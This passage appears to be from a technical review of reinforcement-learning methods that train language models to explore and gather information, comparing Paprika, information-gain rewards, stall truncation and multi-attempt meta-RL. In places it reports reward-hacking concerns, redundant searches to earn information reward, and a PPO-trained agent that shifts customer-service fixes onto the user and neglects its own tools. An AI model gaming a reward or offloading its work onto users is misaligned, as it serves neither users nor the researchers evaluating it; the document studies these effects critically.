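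Luck is a bigger problem in best-arm selection. With five arms, a player who names one at random is right a fifth of the time, so 20 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one win. The preferred attempt may therefore be a lucky guess, and since every game has the same length, we can't use speed to tell which search was better. Another flaw is that the Minesweeper program places the mines only after the first move, so the two games in a pair may have different boards. Tajwar and colleagues point this out themselves, but saw no significant effect on performance.

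### Training on a fixed set of games

The main version of Paprika reinforces the model's own better attempts offline, meaning that Llama plays all the training games before any weights change. In online reinforcement learning, such as the usual forms of PPO and GRPO, the updated model keeps playing new games and training on them. Tajwar and colleagues chose the offline method because it takes less computing power and lets the game-playing and the training run on separate machines.

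The drawback is that the training data come from the initial model and are not updated as the model changes. If training introduces a new bad habit, no pair shows it. Training also can't use an instance that the initial model never solved, because each pair needs a successful attempt. Llama failed all 100 attempts on 611 of the 1,000 Mastermind codes, so those codes contributed nothing to either stage. A model that improved during online training might start to solve some of them and learn from those successes. Tajwar and colleagues expect online training to give larger gains, citing earlier comparisons of online and offline training, but they left it for future work. They also note that a weak starting model or a small sampling budget would limit their method, since it can only select good behaviour that already appears in some attempts.

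### Choosing which games to sample

Most of the cost lay in generating games rather than in updating weights, so the researchers looked for a way to spend attempts where the model would learn most. They measure a task's learning potential by the spread of its scores relative to their average,

$$\nu = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the score}}{\text{mean score}}.$$

If every attempt scores the same, ν is zero and there is nothing to compare. Dividing by the mean puts games with different scoring scales on a common footing. For a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a failure, with success rate p, the formula becomes

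$$\nu = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This strongly favours hard tasks. A task that the model solves 10% of the time gets a value of 3, while one it solves half the time gets 1. The harder task scores higher even though two random attempts at it are less likely to have different outcomes (18% against 50%). At a success rate of zero, the formula gives 0/0. Very hard tasks often have a measured success rate of zero, since 20 attempts at a task with a 1% success rate will all fail about 82% of the time.

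In the experiment, however, the researchers calculated ν from the number of turns and counted each failure as 20 turns. This changes which tasks look promising. The last column below assumes that every win takes eight turns.

| Success rate | ν from wins and failures | ν from turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | undefined | 0 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

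When the formula uses the number of turns, a task that the model never solves gets a value of 0, and one it nearly always solves ranks above one it nearly always fails. The experiment therefore didn't test the formula's tendency to rank hard tasks higher when it uses win-or-fail scores.

Measuring ν for every task would require playing them all, which the method is meant to avoid. The researchers instead assume that similar tasks have similar potential and treat each group of tasks as an arm of a bandit. UCB picks a group, the program draws a random task from it, the model plays that task 20 times, and the resulting ν is the arm's reward. UCB here helps the trainer choose data, and its calculations are never part of the model's input.

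They tried this only within twenty questions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training topics into 477 easy, 726 medium and 296 hard ones, and the model went through three rounds of training on 250 topics each. Each round used new games played by the latest version of the model, so this experiment was partway between offline and online training. Choosing topics with UCB beat choosing them at random by 1.4% in average success rate and by 3.3% in the share of topics solved at least once in four attempts. The gain is small, and it depends on sorting the topics sensibly beforehand. A larger test would let UCB choose among the ten games, whose difficulty varies much more.

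### Results on the trained games

After training on all ten groups, the model did better on new instances from every group. Its average success rate across the groups rose by 47% in relative terms, which is equivalent to going from 20% to about 29%. The model also needed fewer turns in the nine groups where the number of turns can vary, which suggests that its questions and guesses had become more useful. In tests on four groups, the second stage improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, so learning from rejected attempts helped.

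Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether training on any long conversations would help as much. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and GPT models, and it got worse at the games. A lack of practice with many-turn conversations is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Llama played poorly before training. But they suspect the WildChat training damaged the model more broadly, which makes it a weak comparison.

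Paprika caused no clear loss of general ability. The model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 33.5 to 32.8, which is within the uncertainty. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46.7 to 46.2. Scores for following instructions and for difficult mathematics each rose by about a point or less. Both stages used small learning rates, which would help preserve the model's existing abilities.

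All of these gains come from one base model that was weak at some of the games. On *Wordle*, a leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI, Llama 3.3 70B scores 10.2% and GPT-5 scores 94%. That Llama model is a much larger relative of Paprika's base model. Training that corrects a small model's redundant questions may do little for a model that seldom asks them. Tajwar and colleagues tried two small models trained to reason at length, but got no final answer from them even after 10,000 tokens.

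### Leaving one game out

Testing on new secret words can only show whether the model has learned twenty questions. To test whether training teaches a model to gather information in general, the researchers trained separate models, each on nine of the ten groups, and tested each model on the group left out. They report results for a representative set of six groups, and success rose in all six. In best-arm selection, it rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although the training included no bandits or examples from UCB.

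The bandit result is striking, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the trained model still did worse than a fixed routine that never adapts. Pressing each of the five buttons four times and naming the one with the highest total, with ties broken at random, would give the right answer about 76% of the time under this test's payout rules. Second, some of the improvement could come from better formatting. A bandit game takes 21 replies, so a model that gets the format wrong in 2% of them loses about 35% of its games for that reason alone. The other program-run games require the same tags, so training on them could fix the formatting without improving exploration.

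On Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit task, where every pull counts toward regret, training with Paprika lowered regret when there were few arms, but the advantage over the untrained model disappeared as the number of arms grew. By contrast, the benefit of Nie and colleagues' training on UCB's choices had carried over from five arms to twenty. The model may have learned from Paprika's games to keep track of a few options, but not how to divide its pulls among many.

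The held-out games also closely resemble some of the trained ones. A model that never trains on twenty questions still practises narrowing down a secret in guess my city. In Wordle and Mastermind, the player makes a complete guess and learns how close it was, while Battleship and Minesweeper both involve searching a grid. Leaving out one game therefore removes its rules from training but often not the strategy it requires. Holding out similar games together, such as both question-asking games, would have been a more thorough test. The researchers also tested Wordle with words of four letters or of six to ten, and the model trained on all ten groups beat the original model, but this was a variant of a game it had practised with 1,515 words.

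Similar rules weren't enough for transfer either. A model trained on the other nine groups, including Wordle, barely improved on Mastermind. The hard part is finding a code that fits every earlier reply, since each reply gives only the number of matching digits and not which ones they are. A wrong deduction early on can spoil all the guesses after it. The turn limit probably isn't the obstacle, because four replies with 14 possibilities each could in principle distinguish 14^4 = 38,416 cases, and there are only 10,000 codes. Tajwar and colleagues don't expect transfer to every new game, and they say performance on some might get worse, but they think training on more groups would help.

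Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, cite Paprika's 2% success rate at Mastermind as an example of its weak performance. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model over several attempts at the same task. They also object to testing on variants such as Wordle with longer words, because success on these tends to level off quickly and is hard to distinguish from memorization. The first criticism is fair, since Paprika did achieve little at Mastermind, but the 2% isn't comparable with ORBIT's own Mastermind scores because ORBIT's version is easier to win by chance. Its codes have three different digits from 1 to 6, which leaves 120 possibilities. Three different random guesses would succeed 2.5% of the time, while twelve in Paprika's version would succeed 0.12% of the time.

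## Rewarding questions for the information they bring

Paprika and GRPO both score an attempt as a whole, so neither singles out the questions that helped. But a question's effect is often clear as soon as the reply arrives, from whether the reply narrows down the possible answers. Several groups have used this narrowing as a training signal.

### Measuring information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the secret word is one of 16 equally likely words, the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A question that splits the words 8/8 leaves eight candidates, or 3 bits, whatever the answer, so it brings 1 bit. Guessing a single word splits them 1/15. One time in sixteen the guess is right and brings all 4 bits. Otherwise 15 words remain, and the gain is log₂(16/15), about 0.09 bits. On average, the guess brings

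$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 4 + \tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.093 \approx 0.34 \text{ bits}.$$

This average is the expected information gain. Calculating it requires a list of the possible answers and the likely reply under each one, which is easy for 16 words but not for everything a customer might want. A trainer who knows the correct answer y* can instead measure how much one reply raised its log-probability:

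$$\log_2 p(y^* \mid h, q, o) - \log_2 p(y^* \mid h),$$

where h is the context before the question q, and o is the reply. The 8/8 question raises the probability of the right word from 1/16 to 1/8, which is again 1 bit. The single-word guess scores either 4 bits or 0.09. Over many games these scores average out to the expected gain, if the player updates by Bayes' rule, but a lucky guess earns four times as much as the best question.

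*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two rewards in a game of guessing animals. The model trained on expected gain solved 43.3% of games, against 34.0% for the model trained on the gain from the actual reply. Expected gain also worked better for guessing plants and countries, but worse for celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%).

### Self-locking

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's behaviour into choosing questions and updating beliefs, and argue that weakness in either one deprives the other of training signal. If the model ignores replies, a good question doesn't improve its final answer, so training doesn't reinforce the question. If its questions bring no new information, it gets no practice at using evidence. The two-arm game in the theory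 section had the same structure, since trying arm B helped only if the player then stayed with it often enough when it was good.

They looked for this in two tasks while training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. In MediQ, the model questions a simulated patient and picks an answer from a short list. In preference estimation, it asks a user to compare pairs of items and infers how much the user values each attribute. A comparison is uninformative if one item is better on every attribute in question. Reward rose during training in both tasks, but the questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. Belief updating improved only slightly.

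To test whether poor updating was hiding the value of good questions, the researchers kept the questions and replies fixed and let a hand-written rule or a stronger model do the updating. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. In another test, they replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's score from 41.25 to 30.5, but the trained model's only from 61 to 55.5. Training had made the model more accurate and about half as dependent on the patient's replies. The lower dependence could be partly harmless if the model had learned to get more out of the opening description. However, the trained model also stuck to its first judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8, up from 78.7.

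The paper's theorem describes how slowly training escapes from this state. Let I be the increase in the probability of the truth that a perfect Bayesian would get from the model's questions, and C the total of the upward steps in the model's own probability of the truth. When both are small, one update with learning rate η can raise them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

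where α, β_I and β_C are constants that depend on the task. Growth is therefore limited by what is already there. If the limit worked out at 1% per update, going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take more than 230 updates. The theorem makes escape slow rather than impossible, and it rests on several assumptions about how reward and belief are related.

Their remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as good or bad. A question gets +1 if the reply contains new evidence and −1 if it doesn't. For belief updates, the model writes down its confidence in each candidate, and the label depends on whether confidence in the true one went up or down. AREW then shifts credit from bad steps to good ones within each attempt. Suppose two questions were useful and three were not, and the correction strength is 0.6. Each useful question gains 0.6/2 = 0.3 in advantage, and each useless one loses 0.6/3 = 0.2. The changes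 sum to zero, and the reward for the final answer stays the same. If every question in a lost game had an advantage of −0.2, the useful ones would now have +0.1, so training would make them more likely despite the loss.

These are success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The two preference tasks allow questions about two or three attributes at a time, and FloDial is a troubleshooting task.

| Task | PPO | With question labels | With both kinds of label |
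|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes | 24.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Preferences, three attributes | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |
| MediQ | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |

(PPO's MediQ score is lower here than in the "Unknown" test, so the two presumably used different settings.) AREW also beat PPO on all seven of the main tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. But some of the individual gains may be largely due to chance. When Zou and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, the three-attribute score fell from 80.3% to 40.0% with a tenth of them flipped, rose to 65.0% with a fifth, and fell to 30.3% with half. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and by the paper's own analysis they shouldn't help, yet the score with half flipped is still 12 points above PPO's. The researchers take these results as a sign that the method tolerates noise,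 but the results also suggest that scores vary by many points between training runs.

A test on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, showed a different shortcut. The model could fix a phone problem with its own tools or talk the simulated user through the fix. When trained with PPO, it increasingly relied on the user and neglected its own tools, which left it unable to solve the tasks that needed them. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 training steps. Its labels here came from tool errors and from progress markers in the benchmark's scoring program, which a real customer-service system might not have.

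### Cutting off stalled attempts

An earlier paper from the same group, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models how errors in belief updating affect an agent over many turns. It measures the agent's distance from the truth as Ψ = −log b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true state. Its main assumption is that the error in each update grows at least in proportion to Ψ once Ψ is large, so an agent that is already far off also interprets new evidence less accurately. Past some threshold, the errors cancel out the information in the replies and the agent stops making progress on average, which the researchers call a belief trap.

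The useless turns at the end can also make training discourage the good ones at the start. Suppose PPO's critic puts the chance of winning at 0.2 before a good question and 0.6 after it, but the model then makes no further progress and loses. Over the whole attempt, the question's advantage is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so training discourages it. If the attempt ended right after the reply, with the critic's estimate used in place of the result, the advantage would be 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. The paper proves that enough useless turns at the end can reverse the sign of the advantage in this way.

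Their method, T³, stops a training attempt when it detects a stall. The signal depends on the task:

- In a number-guessing game, the model makes a guess that contradicts earlier feedback.
- In a game of identifying hidden circuits, the list of possible circuits hasn't shrunk for three turns.
- In a story puzzle, the judge has answered "unknown" five times in a row.
- In preference estimation, the model's estimate has moved away from the truth twice in a row.

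T³ raised success at circuits from 61.7% to 77.8% with PPO, and at number guessing from 61.3% to 91.4% with GRPO. The number-guessing gain mostly made up for a poor result from GRPO, since PPO reached 91.6% without truncation. Film recommendation gives clearer evidence that ordinary training can do harm. The untrained model chose the right film 27.7% of the time, and all three algorithms lowered this to between 12.0% and 24.3%. With T³, all three beat the untrained model, and the best reached 55.7%. Shorter attempts also cut the number of tokens by up to 34%.

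Some of the benefit comes simply from shorter attempts. Stopping at random with a probability of 10% per step raised the circuit score to 69.0%, achieving almost half of T³'s gain, but stopping half the time lowered it to 13.2%. T³'s advantage shrank on harder versions of the task. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% with T³ and 67.8% without it when trained with ten possible circuits, but 35.7% and 31.5% when trained with 30. Smaller models gained little, perhaps because they fall into the trap so early that not much is left to learn from.

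### Rewarding each search

AREW and T³ use information only to adjust credit. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces IGPO, which makes it part of the reward. The agents answer factual questions by searching the web, often in several steps. After each search, the trainer calculates the probability that the model would now write the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. The reward for the search is the increase in that probability, and the reward for the final turn is a score for word overlap with the correct answer. The method then adds the later turns' normalized rewards to each turn's advantage, so an early search also gets credit for what it made possible.

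IGPO rewards the rise in the answer's probability rather than in its logarithm. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 are both worth 1 bit, but IGPO gives a reward of 0.01 for the first and 0.4 for the second. It therefore favours searches that nearly settle the question over early ones that first make the answer plausible.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and averaged the word-overlap score over seven sets of questions:

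| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The smaller model gained more, which fits the paper's explanation. A weak model often fails every attempt at a question, so GRPO has nothing to compare, while information gain still separates attempts that came close from those that didn't. Wang and colleagues also argue that the second row shows their reward isn't open to reward hacking, meaning that a model can't earn it without doing the task well. That row shows that training on this reward alone didn't collapse, but a model could still pick up wasteful habits.

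An independent comparison found such habits and much smaller gains. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained several methods with the same code, questions and document collection. They tested two formats for search requests, called Hermes and Search-R1, and counted the answers that matched exactly:

| Model and request format | Final answer only | IGPO |
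|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | 45.5% | 29.7% |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the base model follows instructions too poorly for its answer probabilities to be informative, so the reward is mostly noise. They also examined individual searches by Qwen3-8B. The IGPO model searched three times per question, and 40% of what it retrieved overlapped with its earlier results. The model rewarded only for its answer searched twice, with 4% overlap. They attribute the extra, overlapping searches to attempts that end in a wrong answer, where information gain is the only positive signal. The extra searches didn't hurt accuracy on those questions, which was 66.1% with IGPO and 64.0% without.

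The two groups' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ too much for the reward to be the only cause. Wang's agents used Google and could take ten turns, while Zhao's searched a local copy of Wikipedia at most four times. More than a third of Zhao's training questions had supporting pages missing from the standard collection, and adding those pages raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than switching between training methods did. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a similar method, *IG-Search* (2026), beat the best method that rewards whole attempts by 1.6 points. A modest benefit for small models therefore seems more likely than IGPO's original 15 points.

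### Asking users what they meant

Users often leave out information an assistant needs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to help a customer-service agent in such cases. Each time the agent uses a tool, the clarifier can ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward is the increase in the log-probability of the user's true goal from before the question to after the reply, divided by the length of the goal. Silence earns zero and an unhelpful exchange can earn a negative reward, so the clarifier should ask only when a useful reply is likely.

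The clarifier is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 retail conversations and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success rose from 15.4% without a clarifier to 17.8% with the trained one, which asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 before training. Across five agents, the average rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. Single results are uncertain, because a 3-point difference on the 50 airline tasks is only one or two tasks. The weakest agents also had little room for improvement. Qwen3-8B succeeded only 18% of the time even when it received the user's full request at the start.

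One ablation is hard to explain. When the researchers rewarded only the log-probability after the reply, without subtracting the one before, success fell to 12.8%, and they conclude that the subtraction is essential. But the algorithm compares questions asked in the same context, so they all have the same earlier log-probability. Subtracting it shifts every score equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. Unless the two versions treated silence differently, the drop must have come from something else, such as variation between runs.

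Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give separate rewards for the decision to ask and the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, trains one model to both ask and answer. In an example from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, a user asked for the operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted to clarify asked for more context, got the same request back and answered wrongly. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

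For the quality of a question, a frozen copy of the model scores the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the context and once with the reply removed. The question earns 0.3 times the difference in log-probability, within limits. For the decision to ask, the whole attempt gets a bonus or penalty:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
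| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking thus earns 0.6 more reward than staying silent when the request is ambiguous, and 0.3 less when it is clear. Without such a bonus, the model would learn nothing about asking from attempts in which it never asks, because information gain is scored only for questions it does ask.

The ablations on PACIFIC, with Qwen2.5-7B, show what each part does. The score again measures word overlap with the correct answer.

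| Training | Score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The bonus mainly determines how often the model asks. When it asked something, the answer score was 0.768 with the full method and 0.700 without the information-gain reward, so that reward seems to improve the questions themselves. Each figure comes from a single training run.

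Only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so a model that asks on 26% of clear requests would ask mostly unnecessary questions. In a hundred requests with that mix, it would ask on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The same method did much better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

### Where these rewards can go wrong

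The model being trained can distort a reward that depends on its own probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 before a reply and 0.4 after it, a gain of 1 bit. If training lowers the probability before the reply to 0.05, the gain becomes 3 bits although the question is no better. Li and colleagues therefore score questions with a frozen copy of the model, as does *CIGPO* (2026), a relative of IGPO. When Li and colleagues used the current model instead, the score on PACIFIC fell from 0.795 to 0.607. This distortion isn't inevitable, though. IGPO and the customer-service clarifier both score with the current model. Deng and colleagues report that the correct answer's log-probability before the question stayed roughly level during training while its log-probability after the reply rose, which is what real improvement would look like.

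Most of these rewards also need the correct answer during training. Wang and Deng both call this a limitation, since many open-ended tasks have no single correct answer. Li and colleagues respond that ordinary training on final answers needs it too, though their ambiguity bonus also requires an extra label for every request. To label a question, AREW only needs to judge whether the reply contained anything new. *InfoPO* (2026) calculates its information reward without the correct answer, by measuring how much a reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. A misleading reply can also change that action, so InfoPO combines this reward with one for the final result.

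A question can also bring information that doesn't help with the task. For example, a medical question might distinguish between two conditions that have the same treatment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about a patient's hidden condition, and warns that too large a reward may encourage excessive questioning. Basing the reward on the correct final answer, as IGPO does, ties it more closely to the task.

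The opposite mistake is to give no reward to a necessary question. Suppose the task is to work out whether two hidden coins show the same face. Learning the first coin's face leaves the probability of a match at 50%, so the information gain is zero. Learning the second coin's face then gains one full bit. IGPO passes some of that credit back to the first question. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) also adds an estimate of what each question makes possible later, and caps the immediate gain so that one lucky question doesn't dominate.

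The replies in these clarification experiments come from simulated users. A simulator that reveals everything in response to a vague question teaches the model to ask vague questions, so Deng and colleagues used a strict one that gives details only when the question is specific. The simulator's accuracy also matters. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models. With a 7-billion-parameter simulator the PACIFIC score hardly changed (0.783), but with a 3-billion-parameter one it fell to 0.677. In eight conversations that the researchers checked by hand, the 7-billion-parameter simulator's reply always matched what the user was supposed to want, while the 3-billion-parameter simulator's reply matched only once. Neither group trained or tested its model with real users, who may be vague, change their minds or stop answering.

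## Training over several attempts at the same task

Training over several attempts can encourage exploration without measuring information. As in RL², the model sees its earlier attempts at the same task instance, and early actions are also rewarded for later success. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that act over many turns, using a method called LaMer.

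### How LaMer assigns credit

In LaMer, the model gets up to three attempts at each instance, stopping when one succeeds. Every attempt starts from the same state, so a Minesweeper board keeps its mines in the same places. After a failure, the model is told that it failed and asked to write a reflection covering what went wrong and a short plan for the next attempt. The record of the failed attempt and the reflection are then added to the context of the next one.

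The return for an action in turn t of attempt n has two parts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

The first part, g_t^(n), is the reward from that turn to the end of the same attempt, which is all that single-attempt training uses. The sum adds the whole return of each later attempt, g_0^(m), multiplied by γ once for every attempt in between. By default γ is 0.6. With a reward of 1 for success, and leaving out a separate discount between turns, the credit works out like this:

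| Outcome | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at once | 1 | not played | not played |
| Success in the second attempt | 0.6 | 1 | not played |
| Success in the third attempt | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| No success | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that eight first attempts at a hard board all fail, but two of them lead to success in the second attempt. Single-attempt training would score all eight at 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. LaMer scores the two that led to success at 0.6, which is 0.45 above the group's average, and makes them more likely. These figures assume a reward of 1 for success. The experiments used a reward of 10, so the real figures are ten times larger.

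Each reflection receives the reward of the attempt that follows it. An earlier method, *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), rewarded only the reflection and not the actions, so that the model would learn to reflect in general and not just to solve the task at hand. Neither method checks whether a reflection is true. Jiang and colleagues print one in which the trained model recommends a Minesweeper cell because it touches no opened cell, then adds that the cell touches an opened cell showing a 2.

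### The gain comes after the first attempt

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks. In Sokoban, the model pushes two boxes onto targets in a small grid. In Minesweeper, it opens the safe cells of a six-by-six board with three mines. In Webshop, it looks for a product that fits a description in a simulated online shop. The baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. LaMer used the same algorithm with its own returns. For each instance, the baseline learned from 24 independent attempts, and LaMer learned from eight series of up to three attempts each.

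| Task and training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, GiGPO with memory | | | 47.9% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper, GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper, GiGPO with memory | | | 60.4% |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, GiGPO with memory | | | 74.0% |
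| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads GiGPO by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on Minesweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The lead comes almost entirely from the second and third attempts, since on the first LaMer is level with GiGPO on Sokoban and clearly behind on the other two tasks. After failing once at Minesweeper, the LaMer model won 40% of the time on its second attempt, and the GiGPO model won 6% of the time.

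On Minesweeper, LaMer has a lower first-attempt success rate than GiGPO (0.44 versus 0.52) but a higher expected return under the LaMer objective (0.60 versus 0.54). Since a series ends with its first success, the expected return is 0.4P₁ + 0.24P₂ + 0.36P₃, where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the success rates within one, two and three attempts.

In the main comparison, the GiGPO baseline started each attempt without any record of the earlier ones, and mostly repeated itself. It solved 52% of Minesweeper boards in one attempt and 55% within three. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance on every board, three would solve 89%. The rows marked "with memory" come from a fairer test in the appendix, where the GiGPO model was also given its earlier attempts and reflections. That cut LaMer's lead to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on Minesweeper, while its lead on Webshop stayed at 15. These leads better measure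 what LaMer's training adds, although GiGPO had not been trained with such a record.

LaMer may score lower on first attempts because it uses them to gather information, but it may also have had less practice at them, since it trains on only eight first attempts per instance and GiGPO trains on 24. In Sokoban, the prompt contains the whole board and its rules, so there is nothing to discover and the improvement across attempts must come from repairing bad plans. With Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer's Sokoban gain didn't come from adaptation, since it already led by 17.6% to 5.9% on the first attempt and added less than three points afterwards.

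### Memory, discount and unfamiliar versions

Keeping the written reflections in memory helped more than keeping the raw record they were based on. With only the raw record, success within three attempts was 34.8% on Sokoban, below GiGPO. With only the reflections, it was 56.4% on Sokoban and 80.5% on Minesweeper, where this worked better than keeping both. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short plan guides the model better than a long transcript. The best discount varied by task, at about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for Minesweeper. Training took about twice as long as for the baseline because the attempts in a series have to run one after another.

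Both models got worse on boards with more boxes or mines. LaMer stayed ahead, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards but only 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards. The researchers also used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer raised success from 58.1% to 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on moving two objects. It also gained 22 points on cleaning, a chore it had trained on. Part of the gain on the new chores may therefore reflect a general improvement at chores, especially since the model had practised heating objects, which is much like cooling them.

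### Other groups' runs of LaMer

Two later papers, *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reran LaMer on Qwen3-4B as a baseline for their own methods. The table shows LaMer's lead over GiGPO, in percentage points, after the last attempt at the task in each paper.

| Task | Original | Guo's run | Yang's run |
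|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | +11.8 | | −3.1 |
| Minesweeper | +19.3 | +13.1 | |
| Webshop | +13.9 | −7.4 | −9.4 |
| ALFWorld | | −3.1 | +1.5 |
| SciWorld (simulated science tasks) | | +8.6 | |

LaMer's advantage has held up in another group's tests only on Minesweeper. On Webshop, LaMer fell behind in two reruns. Much of that difference comes from the baseline, GiGPO, which gained 1.8 points from its two extra Webshop attempts in the original study and 14.7 in Guo and colleagues' run. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so these reruns don't refute LaMer, but its advantage clearly depends on the setup. Minesweeper is also where one would most expect the advantage to last, since hitting a mine shows exactly where that mine is.

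Guo and colleagues also point to a flaw in how credit is assigned. If the model hits a mine and wins on the next try, the fatal click earns 0.6, as do the sensible clicks before it. That is less than an immediate win would have earned, but more than a failure with no later win. In their method, PivoARL, the model identifies the turn where it first went wrong and restarts from just before it. Only the turns before the mistake share in the later reward. PivoARL reached a 78.1% success rate on Minesweeper within three attempts, compared with 61.5% for LaMer. When mistakes also shared in the later reward, its success rate was only 54.6%. The comparison with LaMer is uneven, though, because PivoARL lets the model undo its mistake, which many real tasks don't allow.

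### Searching again without knowing the score

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Search, a method that trains a model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. After each answer, the model reflects, searches again and gives another answer. Unlike in LaMer, it isn't told whether the previous answer was right. Training scores every answer in the series, so the model loses reward if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

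The method compares each answer's score with the average score of the other series' answers at the same position, and gives each attempt its own difference plus all the later ones. Suppose the others average 0.4 at every position, and one series answers wrong, right, right, scoring 0, 1 and 1. The differences are −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The first attempt gets their sum, 0.8, so training encourages it although its answer was wrong. With a discount of zero, it would get only its own difference, −0.4.

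Xiao and colleagues ran this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 46.0% with credit from later attempts and 43.8% without it. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of credit across attempts than LaMer's comparison with GiGPO. The effect is small, however. Search-R1, the baseline that trains on single attempts, scores 42.1% in one of the paper's tables and 43.5% in another, so differences of a point or so may mean little.

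Search-R1 barely improved when given the same reflection turns at test time, while MR-Search kept improving beyond the three turns it had trained on. Prompting a model to reflect was therefore not enough by itself, which agrees with the result of giving GiGPO a memory. Another variant rewarded only the later answers. Its accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, but fell on all seven of the easier sets. Letting early attempts fail without penalty seems to help only when there is a lot to find out.

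### Changing opponents

The hidden fact in a task can also be another player's habits. In MAGE, the model plays tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker, in sets of three games. The opponent stays the same within a set and changes between sets, and the model has to work out whom it is facing from its record of earlier games.

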